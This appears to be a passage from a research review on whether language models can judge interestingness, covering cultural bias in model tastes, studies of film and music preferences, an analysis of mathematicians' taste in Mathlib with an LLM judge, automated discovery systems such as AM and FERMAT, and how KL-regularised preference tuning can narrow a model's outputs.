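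Sample sizes may account for part of this. The seven countries with the fewest questions are all in Asia or Latin America. Thailand and Vietnam have 52 each, while the United Kingdom has 570. Small samples give noisy averages, which exaggerate both the variation among people and their distance from the models. If half of all questions in every country were open-ended and a model matched that share exactly, the share in a sample of 52 human questions would still differ from the model's by about 0.055 on average, and in a sample of 570 by about 0.017. The models' overall distances from people ranged from 0.25 to 0.42, which is probably too large for noise alone to explain, but noise would widen the gap most outside the West.

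Machine translation has an effect in the same direction, because it can lose rhetorical devices, while questions written in English don't go through it. The cohesion score compares at least two sentences, so people may score higher simply because they explain their situation before asking.

Borah and colleagues also read the human questions and those generated by Llama-3-8B, the smaller of two models from Meta. People often asked about other countries. A British user wondered how the world would differ if Britain had won the War of 1812, and a Brazilian asked which side others would support in a war between the US and Russia. The model's questions were about life in its assigned country, such as how families in Germany handle conflicts. The prompt probably encouraged this, since it told the model to draw on its own cultural context, an instruction the website's users didn't receive. The users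 were also anonymous and had chosen to post, so they may not represent their countries.

The results on topics look quite different. The researchers used the number of questions on each topic as a measure of interest and compared the resulting ranking with each model's. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Llama-3-8B had a weak positive correlation of 0.17. The other five models had negative correlations: −0.09 for Llama-3-70B, −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.16 for Qwen-3-14B, −0.22 for GPT-5 and −0.29 for GPT-4o.

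There was no clear regional pattern. Llama-3-8B matched people in Argentina, France and Brazil best, and its correlations were negative for Mexico and the United Kingdom. The poor match with the United Kingdom suggests that the models do not simply reflect Western interests.

It is also doubtful that the human rankings measure interest. Thailand's ranking rests on about three questions per topic. In nine of the 18 countries, the leading topics that Borah and colleagues list are in alphabetical order, often starting with "Arts and humanities", "Beauty and style" and "Business and finance". Most likely, many topics had equal counts and the software sorted them by name. Borah and colleagues suggest that British users defied a stereotype by ranking the arts above politics, but alphabetical sorting would produce the same order. It could also produce the negative correlations, because the models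 tend to favour family, music, politics and society, which come later in the alphabet.

The models' own rankings don't depend on the website. Llama-3-70B put family and relationships first for 16 of the 18 countries, which supports the claim that models flatten cultural differences. GPT-5 did so for only nine, and put politics first for Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Whether tuning explains the poor fit

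Llama-3-8B was closest to people in both topics and style, and GPT-5 was furthest from them in style. Borah and colleagues conjecture that larger models match people less closely because they undergo heavier preference tuning, which pushes their output towards a generic, Western norm.

In their appendix, Llama-3-8B does better than GPT-5 on two sets of questions about cultural norms. On NormAd, which asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable in a named country, Llama-3-8B was right 70.5% of the time and GPT-5 53.7%. But the two models also differ in size, training data and developer, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. A proper test would compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the same model after tuning. Size alone seems to matter little, since the two Llama models were about equally far from people in style (0.25 and 0.27).

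Borah and colleagues also tried to improve the fit by training Llama-3-8B further on questions that people in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the Philippines had posted on Yahoo! Answers and in Reddit forums about those countries. The best method used Reddit questions, each preceded by an invented remark that might prompt it, and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. Further training narrowed the gap between the model and people by up to 50%.

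Most of the gain was in style. Of the 24 trained versions, only two matched people's rankings of topics better than the original model did with a prompt alone. Their correlations were 0.43 and 0.32, against 0.26 for the prompted original, and the worst version scored −0.50. With 24 attempts and only three countries, the best result may be partly luck. A modest amount of local text can evidently teach a model to phrase questions as people in a country do, but there is little sign that it teaches the model which topics interest them.

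### Rankings of the world's music

A preference for the West is clearer when models name musicians. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a French model, to name the "Top 100" bands, singers, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then give each one's country of origin. In a second task, the models rated the music of every country on six qualities, including creativity, complexity and tradition. Kruspe ran each task three times per language, in English, Spanish and Chinese for ChatGPT and in English and French for Mixtral.

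Western musicians, especially Americans, dominated the lists, while Asian and African musicians were almost absent. The lists of composers were more European but still included a surprising number of Americans. Western countries also scored highest in the ratings, Asian and African countries scored much lower, and South America fell in between.

The exception was tradition, on which ChatGPT rated India higher and Mixtral rated African countries higher, mainly French-speaking ones. Kruspe suggests that the models learned about this music from writing on folk or "world" music. An AI judge with that association might rate an Indian piece highly as heritage but give it no credit for what is inventive about it.

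A request for a "Top 100" can be read as a question about fame, and American musicians are famous in much of the world. Kruspe had no human ratings for comparison, so it's impossible to tell from the lists alone whether they show bias or accurately reflect the music market. Fame is a less convincing explanation for the ratings of creativity and complexity.

Film recommendations show a similar default. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) reports that 91.3% of the films Google's Gemma 3 12B recommended to a user with no stated traits were Western. The share fell to 48% when the prompt described the user as Chinese and to 22% for a Japanese user. The model could therefore recommend many non-Western films, but it rarely did so when the prompt didn't describe the user.

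Changing the language of the prompt had less effect in Kruspe's experiments. Spanish prompts slightly raised the standing of Spain and South America. Chinese prompts put slightly more Chinese musicians on the lists, but in the ratings they favoured the United States and India, not necessarily China. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its tests of cultural sensitivity, prompts in the local language worked better for Spain, France and Germany, while English prompts worked better for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. The researchers suggest that much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English. The differences were at most 6.3 percentage points across only seven countries, so the explanation is tentative.

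In other settings, language matters more. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a model could usually match an answer to the culture of its original language, even after the answer had been translated into English. But the direction of the effect varies by model. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), prompts in a user's native language moved Claude towards more collectivist values and Gemini towards more individual autonomy, compared with English prompts that named the same country. Translating an AI judge's prompt may therefore not make its judgments less Western.

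### Popular taste and critics' taste

These preferences may reflect internet-typical taste, meaning a liking for whatever people discuss most online. Jee and Shaw (2026) tested that idea on films in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. They chose 80 films that appear only on a list of films critics rank highly, 80 that appear only on a list of the highest-grossing films, and 40 that appear on both. Eight models from American, French and Chinese developers each answered the question "Which of these two films do you prefer?" 20,000 times.

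If volume of discussion decided the matter, the commercial hits should have won. Their median number of user votes on IMDb, a film database, was 312,582, against 26,432 for the critics' films. Yet every model preferred the critics' films, and within each family the larger model did so more strongly:

| Developer | Smaller model chose the critics' film | Larger model chose the critics' film |
|---|---|---|
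| OpenAI | 70.3% | 87.8% |
| Anthropic | 65.6% | 77.7% |
| Mistral | 77.1% | 84.1% |
| Alibaba | 66.3% | 79.7% |

Larger models may simply know more about obscure films. The results for OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since size made little difference for films with both kinds of success. The smaller model chose these over purely commercial successes 89.5% of the time, and the larger model did so 90.2% of the time. With Anthropic's models, the figure rose from 79.9% to 91.4%. Even a small model should know such famous films, so something besides knowledge must change with size.

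To find out what influences the choices, Jee and Shaw gave each film a strength score using the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a film of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b), so a film of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. They tried to predict the logarithm of each film's strength from its era, its number of IMDb votes, its average IMDb user rating and the list it came from.

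The user rating was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on IMDb's ten-point scale was associated with an increase in strength of 0.71 standard deviations. The median rating was 7.81 for the critics' films and 6.98 for the commercial ones, which corresponds to a difference in strength of about 0.59 standard deviations. IMDb ratings come from the public, so much of the apparent deference to critics is agreement with people who like films enough to rate them. Critics' opinions also count separately, since a film from the critics' list was still about 0.70 standard deviations stronger than a commercial film of the same era with the same rating and number of votes.

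The models' film preferences were not narrowly Western. Their five overall favourites included two Japanese films, *Spirited Away* and *Yojimbo*, and an Indian one, *Pather Panchali*. Jee and Shaw had chosen mostly non-English films for the critics' group, so such films had ample opportunity to rank highly. However, the critics' list leans towards Western European and North American traditions. It therefore reflects a canon (the works a community teaches, lists and praises as landmarks) that includes foreign films largely by the standards of English-speaking critics. Films that only critics in India or Japan consider landmarks might do much worse.

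The models' film rankings depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asking which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste produced very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.85. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience produced a ranking that correlated with those at only about 0.3. The models can evidently predict popular taste separately from their own stated preferences. Jee and Shaw did not test the word "interesting", so it is unclear which of the two rankings a model would produce if asked to judge interestingness.

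A model's own writing can look much more popular in taste. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that models produce kitsch, which has the surface features of art but is made for mass appeal. It relies on emotions most people share, uses a familiar style, and adds little to how people see its subject. Klinge and colleagues took ten winning entries from a very-short-story competition and had GPT-4o reduce each to a premise, then write a new story from that premise without seeing the original. Then 101 readers compared the pairs without knowing which story was which.

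Readers preferred the model's story to the human one in 67% of ratings. Whether they found it kitschier depended on how they defined kitsch. Readers who defined it as emotionally charged writing found the model's story kitschier 85% of the time, compared with 32% for those who defined it as bad art. Readers who defined it as easy, instantly accessible reading preferred the model's story 80% of the time when they found it kitschier and 52% of the time when they found the human one kitschier. These readers seem to have liked the model's stories partly because the stories were easy to read.

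A jury had picked the human stories as winners, so the experiment compares ordinary readers with a jury as much as it compares a model with people. Klinge and colleagues attribute the kitsch to training, because learning to predict text rewards common phrasing and preference tuning rewards whatever raters like. They could not test this explanation because they had only one tuned model and no base model for comparison. Their experiment also shows how GPT-4o writes, not how it judges, and the model might still prefer the jury's choices if asked.

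Together, the two studies suggest that models have learned both critical and popular taste. They favour acclaimed works when asked what they prefer, and at least one writes stories that please ordinary readers. Works that satisfy both tastes may be the safest answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) examined how a model's answers to a question about albums change when the user states a musical taste. The model usually chose Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, a huge seller that critics also admire. When the user mentioned Miles Davis, it chose one of his albums, but when the user mentioned the rapper Eminem, it chose Pink Floyd even more often than usual.

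Neither taste is an obvious guide for open-ended search. Jee and Shaw gave the models only a title and a year, so the models had to rely mostly on what they had learned about each film. A new task or research idea has no reputation yet, so a judge may instead judge it by how closely it resembles things that people already admire. This would count against a stepping stone whose value nobody has recognised.

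### The text behind these tastes

A possible source of the bias towards the West is the mix of languages in the training text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, although English speakers make up 18.5% of the world's population. Chinese is used on 5.6% of the pages, while its speakers make up 14.3% of the population. For Arabic, the figures are 0.7% and 4.1%.

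The models' training text appears to be far more English than the web. Developers seldom publish the language breakdown, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and identifying their languages. They put the English share at 92% for Llama 3.1, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, whose text was also 23% Chinese. Even the text of LLM-jp, a Japanese model, was an estimated 63% English and 36% Japanese. The method ranked the languages in roughly the right order for Llama 2, whose developers did publish figures, but this supports the ranking more than the exact percentages.

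Whether a model prefers *Yojimbo* to *Cars 2* depends more on the kinds of writing in its training data than on the share of each language. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogs, Wikipedia and Fandom (which hosts fan-written encyclopedias) among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Developers then filter it. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), one widely used filtered version, C4, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news sites such as the *New York Times*.

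These sources could plausibly produce both tastes. Newspaper reviews, encyclopedia articles and lists of great films record which works critics admire. Fan sites and blogs record popular enthusiasm, although much of the mass audience may express its opinions in the missing social media posts. Jee and Shaw also point to course syllabi and scholarly commentary, which educated readers write mainly for one another. But none of these studies traced a preference to particular documents. Jee and Shaw acknowledge that the liking for acclaimed films could also have come from the people who rated answers during preference tuning.

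### Models trained on other languages

If the corpus determines taste, models trained on different text should have different tastes. Training on more local text does improve local knowledge. Takase and Honda tested models on questions about Japanese culture and found that scores rose with the logarithm of the computing power used to train on Japanese text. On one set of questions, further training on Japanese raised a version of Llama 3.1 from 30.7 to 58.3. Sarashina, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, scored 52.0, while a Qwen model ten times its size scored 26.8. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models generally beat American ones on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry.

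But a model can know a tradition well without preferring it. In the film study, Alibaba's models favoured the same kind of films as the American and French ones, even though Takase and Honda estimate that 16% of the training text for Qwen 2.5, the generation tested, was Chinese. One reason may be that far more of it, an estimated 78%, was English. Jee and Shaw also asked every question in English, so a Chinese preference might appear only when the questions are in Chinese.

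Comparisons of values give mixed results. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Chinese and American models answered in their developers' main languages, and each group generally reflected the values of its home country. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was an exception, and on one scale it expressed the most indulgent values of any model tested. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that models often showed the opposite of the cultural pattern psychologists would expect from their origin. For example, an American image generator produced more of the "holistic" compositions associated with East Asia than a Chinese one did.

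Some apparent matches between a model and a country come from the method of measurement. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the Wasserstein distance to compare three models' answers with those of people in several countries. Bielik, a Polish model, and Gemma, an American one, both came closest to Chinese respondents. The researchers' explanation is that models tend to produce certain patterns of response, and some populations' patterns are easier to match. A close match with a country's answers is therefore weak evidence that a model shares that country's outlook.

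Models from different developers also have many of the same gaps in cultural understanding. *CultureForest* (2026) ranked countries by how accurately each model reasoned about their social norms. The correlations between the models' rankings were mostly between 0.52 and 0.76 when the models chose from fixed answers, and rose to between 0.72 and 0.98 when they wrote freely. If judgments of interest follow the same pattern, adding a judge from another developer may do little to improve judgments about cultures that all the models understand poorly.

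Changing the preference data may be more effective than changing the developer. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) introduces ARABPREF, a collection of preferences about social behaviour from all 22 countries of the Arab League. Training on it made the models' behaviour more culturally appropriate, in both Arabic and English, than training on existing collections. Preference data could in principle teach a model local tastes in the same way. But ARABPREF covers how people should behave, so a model trained on it could learn how to greet an elder in Oman without learning which stories Omanis find interesting.

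## What mathematicians single out, and how well a model predicts it

A model can inherit a single expert taste only if experts largely share one. Mathematics is a good field for checking whether they do, because mathematicians leave many records of which results they value, and formal libraries show exactly what each result states, how its proof works and which earlier results it needs. Gangloff used these records to measure how much mathematicians' tastes overlap and how well a language model predicts their choices. The records reflect decisions mathematicians made in the course of their own work, unlike the ratings of contest problems, which researchers asked for.

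### Inferring taste from choices

Most of the data come from Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Gangloff analysed 237,115 hand-written theorems and three ways people single some of them out. Contributors list the main results of a file at its top, and have marked 3,205 theorems this way. Curators keep four lists, which range from 100 famous theorems to the topics of an undergraduate curriculum. Finally, 1,684 theorems have names in the library's comments, such as Fermat's little theorem, and Gangloff treats these names as choices of the wider mathematical community. Any two of these three sets share only 3% to 10% of their combined theorems.

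Gangloff treats each group as an evaluator that gives weights to measurable features of a theorem. The features include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, the mix of subfields its proof draws on, and how surprising a language model finds the statement. A group's score for theorem x is a weighted sum,

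I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x),

where each φ is the theorem's percentile on one feature within its subfield and each w is the weight the group gives that feature. Nobody reports these weights, so a logistic regression estimates them by finding the values that best separate the theorems a group singled out from the rest.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a theorem the group singled out above one from the same subfield that the group did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

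For comparison, Qwen2.5-32B, a language model released in 2024, rated each theorem from 0 to 9 for how significant working mathematicians would consider it. The model received each theorem's statement without its name.

| Predictor | Marked as main results | On curated lists | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
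| All features available at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Combining the features with the judge works better than using either alone, so they evidently capture partly different information. Still, an AUROC of 0.783 means that, on average, about 22% of the unmarked theorems rank above a marked one, which would be some 50,000 theorems if that rate held across the library. Such a score is probably more useful for discarding routine lemmas than for picking out the few best results.

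### How much of the taste is shared

Gangloff fitted a single model with one common set of weights and a small deviation for each group, then ranked each group's theorems by the common weights alone. The share of a group's signal that survives is

share = (A_common − 0.5) / (A_own − 0.5),

where A_common is the AUROC with the common weights and A_own is the AUROC with the group's own. For the marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. For the curated lists it is 99%, and for the named theorems 98%.

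These figures are somewhat inflated, because the common weights come partly from the choices of the group they are tested on. A harder test applies weights learned from one group to another group. By the same formula, these weights keep between 73% and 95% of the signal, and the figure is lowest when weights learned from named theorems are applied to marked ones. That is still a lot of agreement, but it covers only the tastes that the features can measure. If two mathematicians care about elegance to different degrees and no feature measures elegance, their disagreement appears only as noise.

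The common weights favour a theorem whose proof is long relative to its statement and rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields. They also favour novelty relative to earlier results, but penalize statements that a general language model predicts poorly. In about 70% of pairs, the model predicts the listed or named theorem's statement better than the other statement. For marked theorems the figure is about 51%, close to chance. The model may predict famous theorems better because they appear many times in its training data, or because they concern common concepts. In either case, a judge trained on lists and names would learn some preference for familiar statements from the experts' own choices.

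When Gangloff gave each subfield its own weights, they predicted that subfield's choices slightly worse than weights pooled over all subfields, by 0.010 to 0.026. Weights for a single subfield are noisier because they rest on fewer examples, and any real difference in taste between subfields was too small to make up for that. The features may also be too coarse to detect such a difference. For example, algebraists might prize classifications and probabilists sharp estimates, but no feature distinguishes the two kinds of result.

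Individual taste was easier to find. Gangloff examined which results 500 prolific authors on arXiv, a site where mathematicians post their papers, chose to state in their introductions. Gangloff split each author's papers into two halves and used each half to estimate how that author's weights differ from everyone else's. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. Personal differences in taste are therefore stable but small, and knowing them raised the AUROC on an author's other papers by only 0.008.

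### Agreement and objectivity

Mathlib's contributors have similar training and know the same famous theorems, so they may agree only because they learned the same taste. Gangloff therefore checks how far the agreement extends to other communities, and calls a shared taste "more objective" the further it extends. Complete objectivity is unattainable on this account because the only groups available for testing are people doing mathematics today.

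In 20,144 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2018, separate weights for each of the roughly 30 categories were again not useful. But the features work poorly on ordinary papers, where most dependencies between results are implicit. For predicting which results authors put in the introduction, features of the statement reached an AUROC of only 0.529, features of the proof 0.626, and the judge 0.669. Predictors this weak could easily miss differences between fields.

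Two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, come from separate communities and use different logics. Gangloff applied Mathlib's common weights to them, using the five features that all three libraries share. On a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, Mathlib's weights scored 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath. On HOL Light's theorems named after a person, Mathlib's weights did better than weights fitted to HOL Light, scoring 0.749 against 0.715.

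This is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks. Mathlib's curators use the same list of 100 theorems, and all three communities inherited names such as Sylow's and Lagrange's theorems from the same history. The result shows that the same features mark out celebrated theorems when different people formalize them in different logics, but not that separate communities would have chosen to celebrate the same theorems.

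The transfer failed for results with other kinds of names, which in Metamath are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. The weights from Mathlib tended to rank these below ordinary theorems (AUROC 0.416). Elementary laws have short proofs and depend on few earlier results, so weights that favor depth rank them low, even though much later mathematics relies on these laws.

None of these groups includes applied mathematicians or the scientists who use mathematics, whose taste might differ. Gangloff acknowledges this gap, and also that reviewers and curators may be more conservative than the community they represent.

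According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Sa, Alcock and colleagues suggested in 2024 that mathematicians may apply different absolute standards of beauty yet agree on which objects are more beautiful than others. Gangloff's method would count that as agreement, because AUROC depends only on order. In *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics* (2017), Johnson and Steinerberger asked people with varying mathematical experience to match proofs with paintings and music. Their results suggest that people perceive the character of a proof in similar ways, which would be hard to explain by mathematical training alone. However, people who agree on a proof's character may still disagree about whether it is interesting.

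### What the judge knows about the canon

The computed score uses features of the proof, which gives it an advantage over a judge that sees only the statement. Gangloff therefore also showed the judge the proofs for about 24,000 theorems. The judge then did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and better on curated lists (0.820 to 0.775). This is a good result for the judge because the features' weights had been fitted to the choices of these same groups, while the judge had no such training.

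Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on lists to knowledge of the mathematical canon. He rejects the simpler explanation that the judge recognises famous statements, because the lead was about the same on every list, including the undergraduate curriculum, and because the judge trailed the features on named theorems. The second reason is stronger, since standard undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks and a model could easily have memorised them too.

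The wording of the prompt may also have led the judge to rely on the canon. It explained interestingness as how "significant or central" mathematicians would consider a result, and described a score of 9 as "a famous landmark theorem", so a judge that followed these instructions would rate how famous a result was likely to be. A prompt about what to explore next might produce a different ranking.

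To test whether the judge was recalling particular papers, Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the models were released. If it had been, it should have done worse on these than on older papers, but it did slightly better (AUROC 0.702 against 0.674), probably because the older papers' source files were often incomplete. The judge can therefore recognise the main results of papers it has never read. The test cannot show that it judges them independently of the canon, because new papers mostly develop established topics and their authors know what readers already admire.

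Knowing which theorems are famous helps a model most when it has to predict which ones curators will list. The judge predicted well which theorems would later be added to Mathlib's lists, with AUROCs between 0.845 and 0.891. Its top choices included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were classics long before anyone formalized them. It did much worse at predicting which results in a paper later authors would cite by number, with an AUROC of 0.591. The paper's own authors gave a better signal, since whether they stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma together gave 0.625.

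Theorems join the canon after people have taught them, used them and seen what followed from them, but an open-ended search has to recognise a stepping stone before any of that has happened. The choices in Mathlib also have little to do with which theorems others build on. Later use alone predicts the choices poorly, and adding it to the other features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. A judge could match these choices perfectly and still discard a plain lemma on which many later proofs depend. Counts of use are also an imperfect measure of a stepping stone, because results can score highly for being technically convenient, but they do reflect what a result made possible.

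### New definitions and close variants

A good definition often lets people state and prove results that would otherwise be hard even to notice. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions. The judge predicted which definitions were marked with an AUROC of 0.549, barely better than guessing. Computed features reached 0.609, and later use reached 0.677. Weights learned from theorems were almost useless for definitions, at 0.522.

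The form of a definition does little to predict how much it will be used later. Gangloff took 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be the most used in the current version of the library. Features of a definition's form added nothing to the prediction once its use in July 2024 was known. Gangloff suggests that a search should keep new definitions provisionally, try to prove things with them, and judge them by the results. This takes more work than asking a model for a verdict, but it avoids rejecting a definition before anyone can know its value.

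The judge also had trouble choosing between versions of the same theorem. For 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants, and kept those that an automated prover could prove. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original theorem above all its other variants 45% of the time, compared with 26% for a random choice.

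The computed features scored higher, at 62%, mostly because of a leak. One feature measured how surprising a statement was given the text before it in the file, which the file's author had written to lead up to the real theorem. Without such features, and with trivial variants included, the score was right in 33% of groups, compared with 34% for the judge and 21% for a random choice. Even the small gain over random choice came from recognising how the language model builds each type of variant. Weights trained without special cases ranked the real theorem above a special case in only 16% of pairs.

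A search produces many near-variants, and its choice among them affects which results it can reach. A lemma proved only for even numbers doesn't help when a later proof needs it for odd ones. Choosing well takes mathematical understanding, so a current model might do better than these judges from 2024. A stronger model may improve less on definitions, if their form really carries so little information about their use.

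### Measures of interest without human ratings

Some systems try to avoid inherited taste by computing interest directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes Minimo, a program that rates a problem as interesting if it can only just solve it. This measure depends heavily on the prover, because a stronger one would select different problems.

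In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a theorem by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement, after definitions and lemmas have shortened both. Their extreme example is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 in fewer than k symbols. A few symbols can describe an enormous k, but the proof's length must be at least on the order of √k. Choosing a larger k therefore raises the score without adding a new idea. On Mathlib, a simpler version of the ratio agreed with mathematicians on about two-thirds of pairs. Gangloff points out that a routine calculation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

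Another approach is to learn the measure. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program starts from a few definitions and combines them into new concepts and conjectures. A language model writes short programs that score how interesting each concept is, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies those that lead to the most discoveries. Starting from basic arithmetic, runs with the best evolved measures found an average of 22 to 24 target items, compared with 4.4 for random choices and 8.6 for a hand-written preference for simple concepts. Runs with measures that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt averaged only 6.5, so its knowledge of human mathematics did not enable it to write a good scoring rule that way.

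The reward for this kind of measure depends on what humans select, although Gangloff describes the measure as learned independently of it. A measure was rewarded only for leading the program to the 180 target concepts, conjectures and theorems, which came from a number theory textbook. It received nothing for a valuable concept that the book leaves out. The best measures also overrated equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

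An earlier program, AM, used hand-written rules that Lenat gathered more directly from mathematicians, which is why he called them "compiled hindsight" (*AM*, 1976). It began with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and 250 of these rules of thumb for developing them. Each concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which the rules raised or lowered as the program explored. AM rediscovered numbers, multiplication and primes. Of its 200 or so new concepts, Lenat judged about 130 acceptable and two dozen significant. Lenat and Brown later concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the program's main limit was that it could not discover new rules for the fields it opened up. Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's early promise was not fulfilled.

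Lenat, an expert judge, would have rejected the starting points of his program's two most original discoveries. One began with numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat thought the program was wasting its time on these and that primes were far more valuable. The program's rules kept giving the topic high priority, and it found a pattern in how such numbers factor into primes. Lenat later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same pattern. The other discovery came from applying a conjecture about sums of primes, which Lenat had considered useless, to angles. Two cases prove little, especially when the person reporting them wrote the program.

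Lenat also tested uninformative initial ratings by setting the worth of every starting concept to 200 and letting the program revise the ratings as usual. It made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. The program took longer to explore underrated concepts, then raised their ratings when they proved fruitful. When he instead held the worth of every concept, including new ones, at 200 for the whole run, the delays grew as the program went on.

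## Why preference tuning can narrow a model's taste

Lenat's program could raise its rating of a concept that proved fruitful, whereas a language model used as a judge usually keeps the preferences it had before the search began. Some of these come from preference tuning. Borah and colleagues suspected that tuning is why larger models match people's questions less closely, and Klinge and colleagues partly blamed it for kitsch, but neither group could test this. The mathematics of preference tuning explains how it can narrow what a model writes, but it is less clear whether tuning also narrows what a model judges to be interesting.

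### From paired comparisons to a tuned model

A base model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way of changing those probabilities, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the base model on good example answers. The model then produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as coffee and tea when asked to suggest a drink. Human raters choose the answer they prefer in each pair.

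A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits the raters' choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Jee and Shaw did for films, with an answer's strength set to e^r:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap between the two rewards that fits their choices is log(p/(1 − p)).

Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Training on reward alone would encourage answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

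(average reward) − β × (average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))),

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this stage, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and both averages are over the tuned model's answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. That starting point may be a pure base model or one that has already learned from example answers. The mathematics is the same, so "base probability" here covers both.

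At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Tuning therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews several algorithms that developers can use to pursue this goal. Proximal policy optimization follows the steps above. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, so the reward is implicit in how far each answer's probability has moved. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. The formula for the optimum describes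 where training would end if it succeeded completely, but real training usually stops short of that.

### How a majority becomes nearly unanimous

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(4.05), or about 58. If the base model gave the two answers equal probability, the tuned model chooses A about 98% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

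| Share of raters who prefer A | Probability of A if β = 1 | If β = 0.1 | If β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

These numbers are illustrative, because they assume only two answers and perfect training, but small values of β are realistic. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers have the same base probability and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

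The reward model in this example matched the 60–40 split exactly, so better preference data alone would not remove the distortion. Xiao and colleagues stress that the distortion comes from the training objective and would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly.

The penalty guarantees that every answer the base model could have produced remains possible, but it sets no useful minimum on how likely each one is. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives each of these answers some probability, and concludes from this that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers. Yet an answer with a probability of 1 in 10^43 would satisfy the guarantee, and nobody would ever see it.

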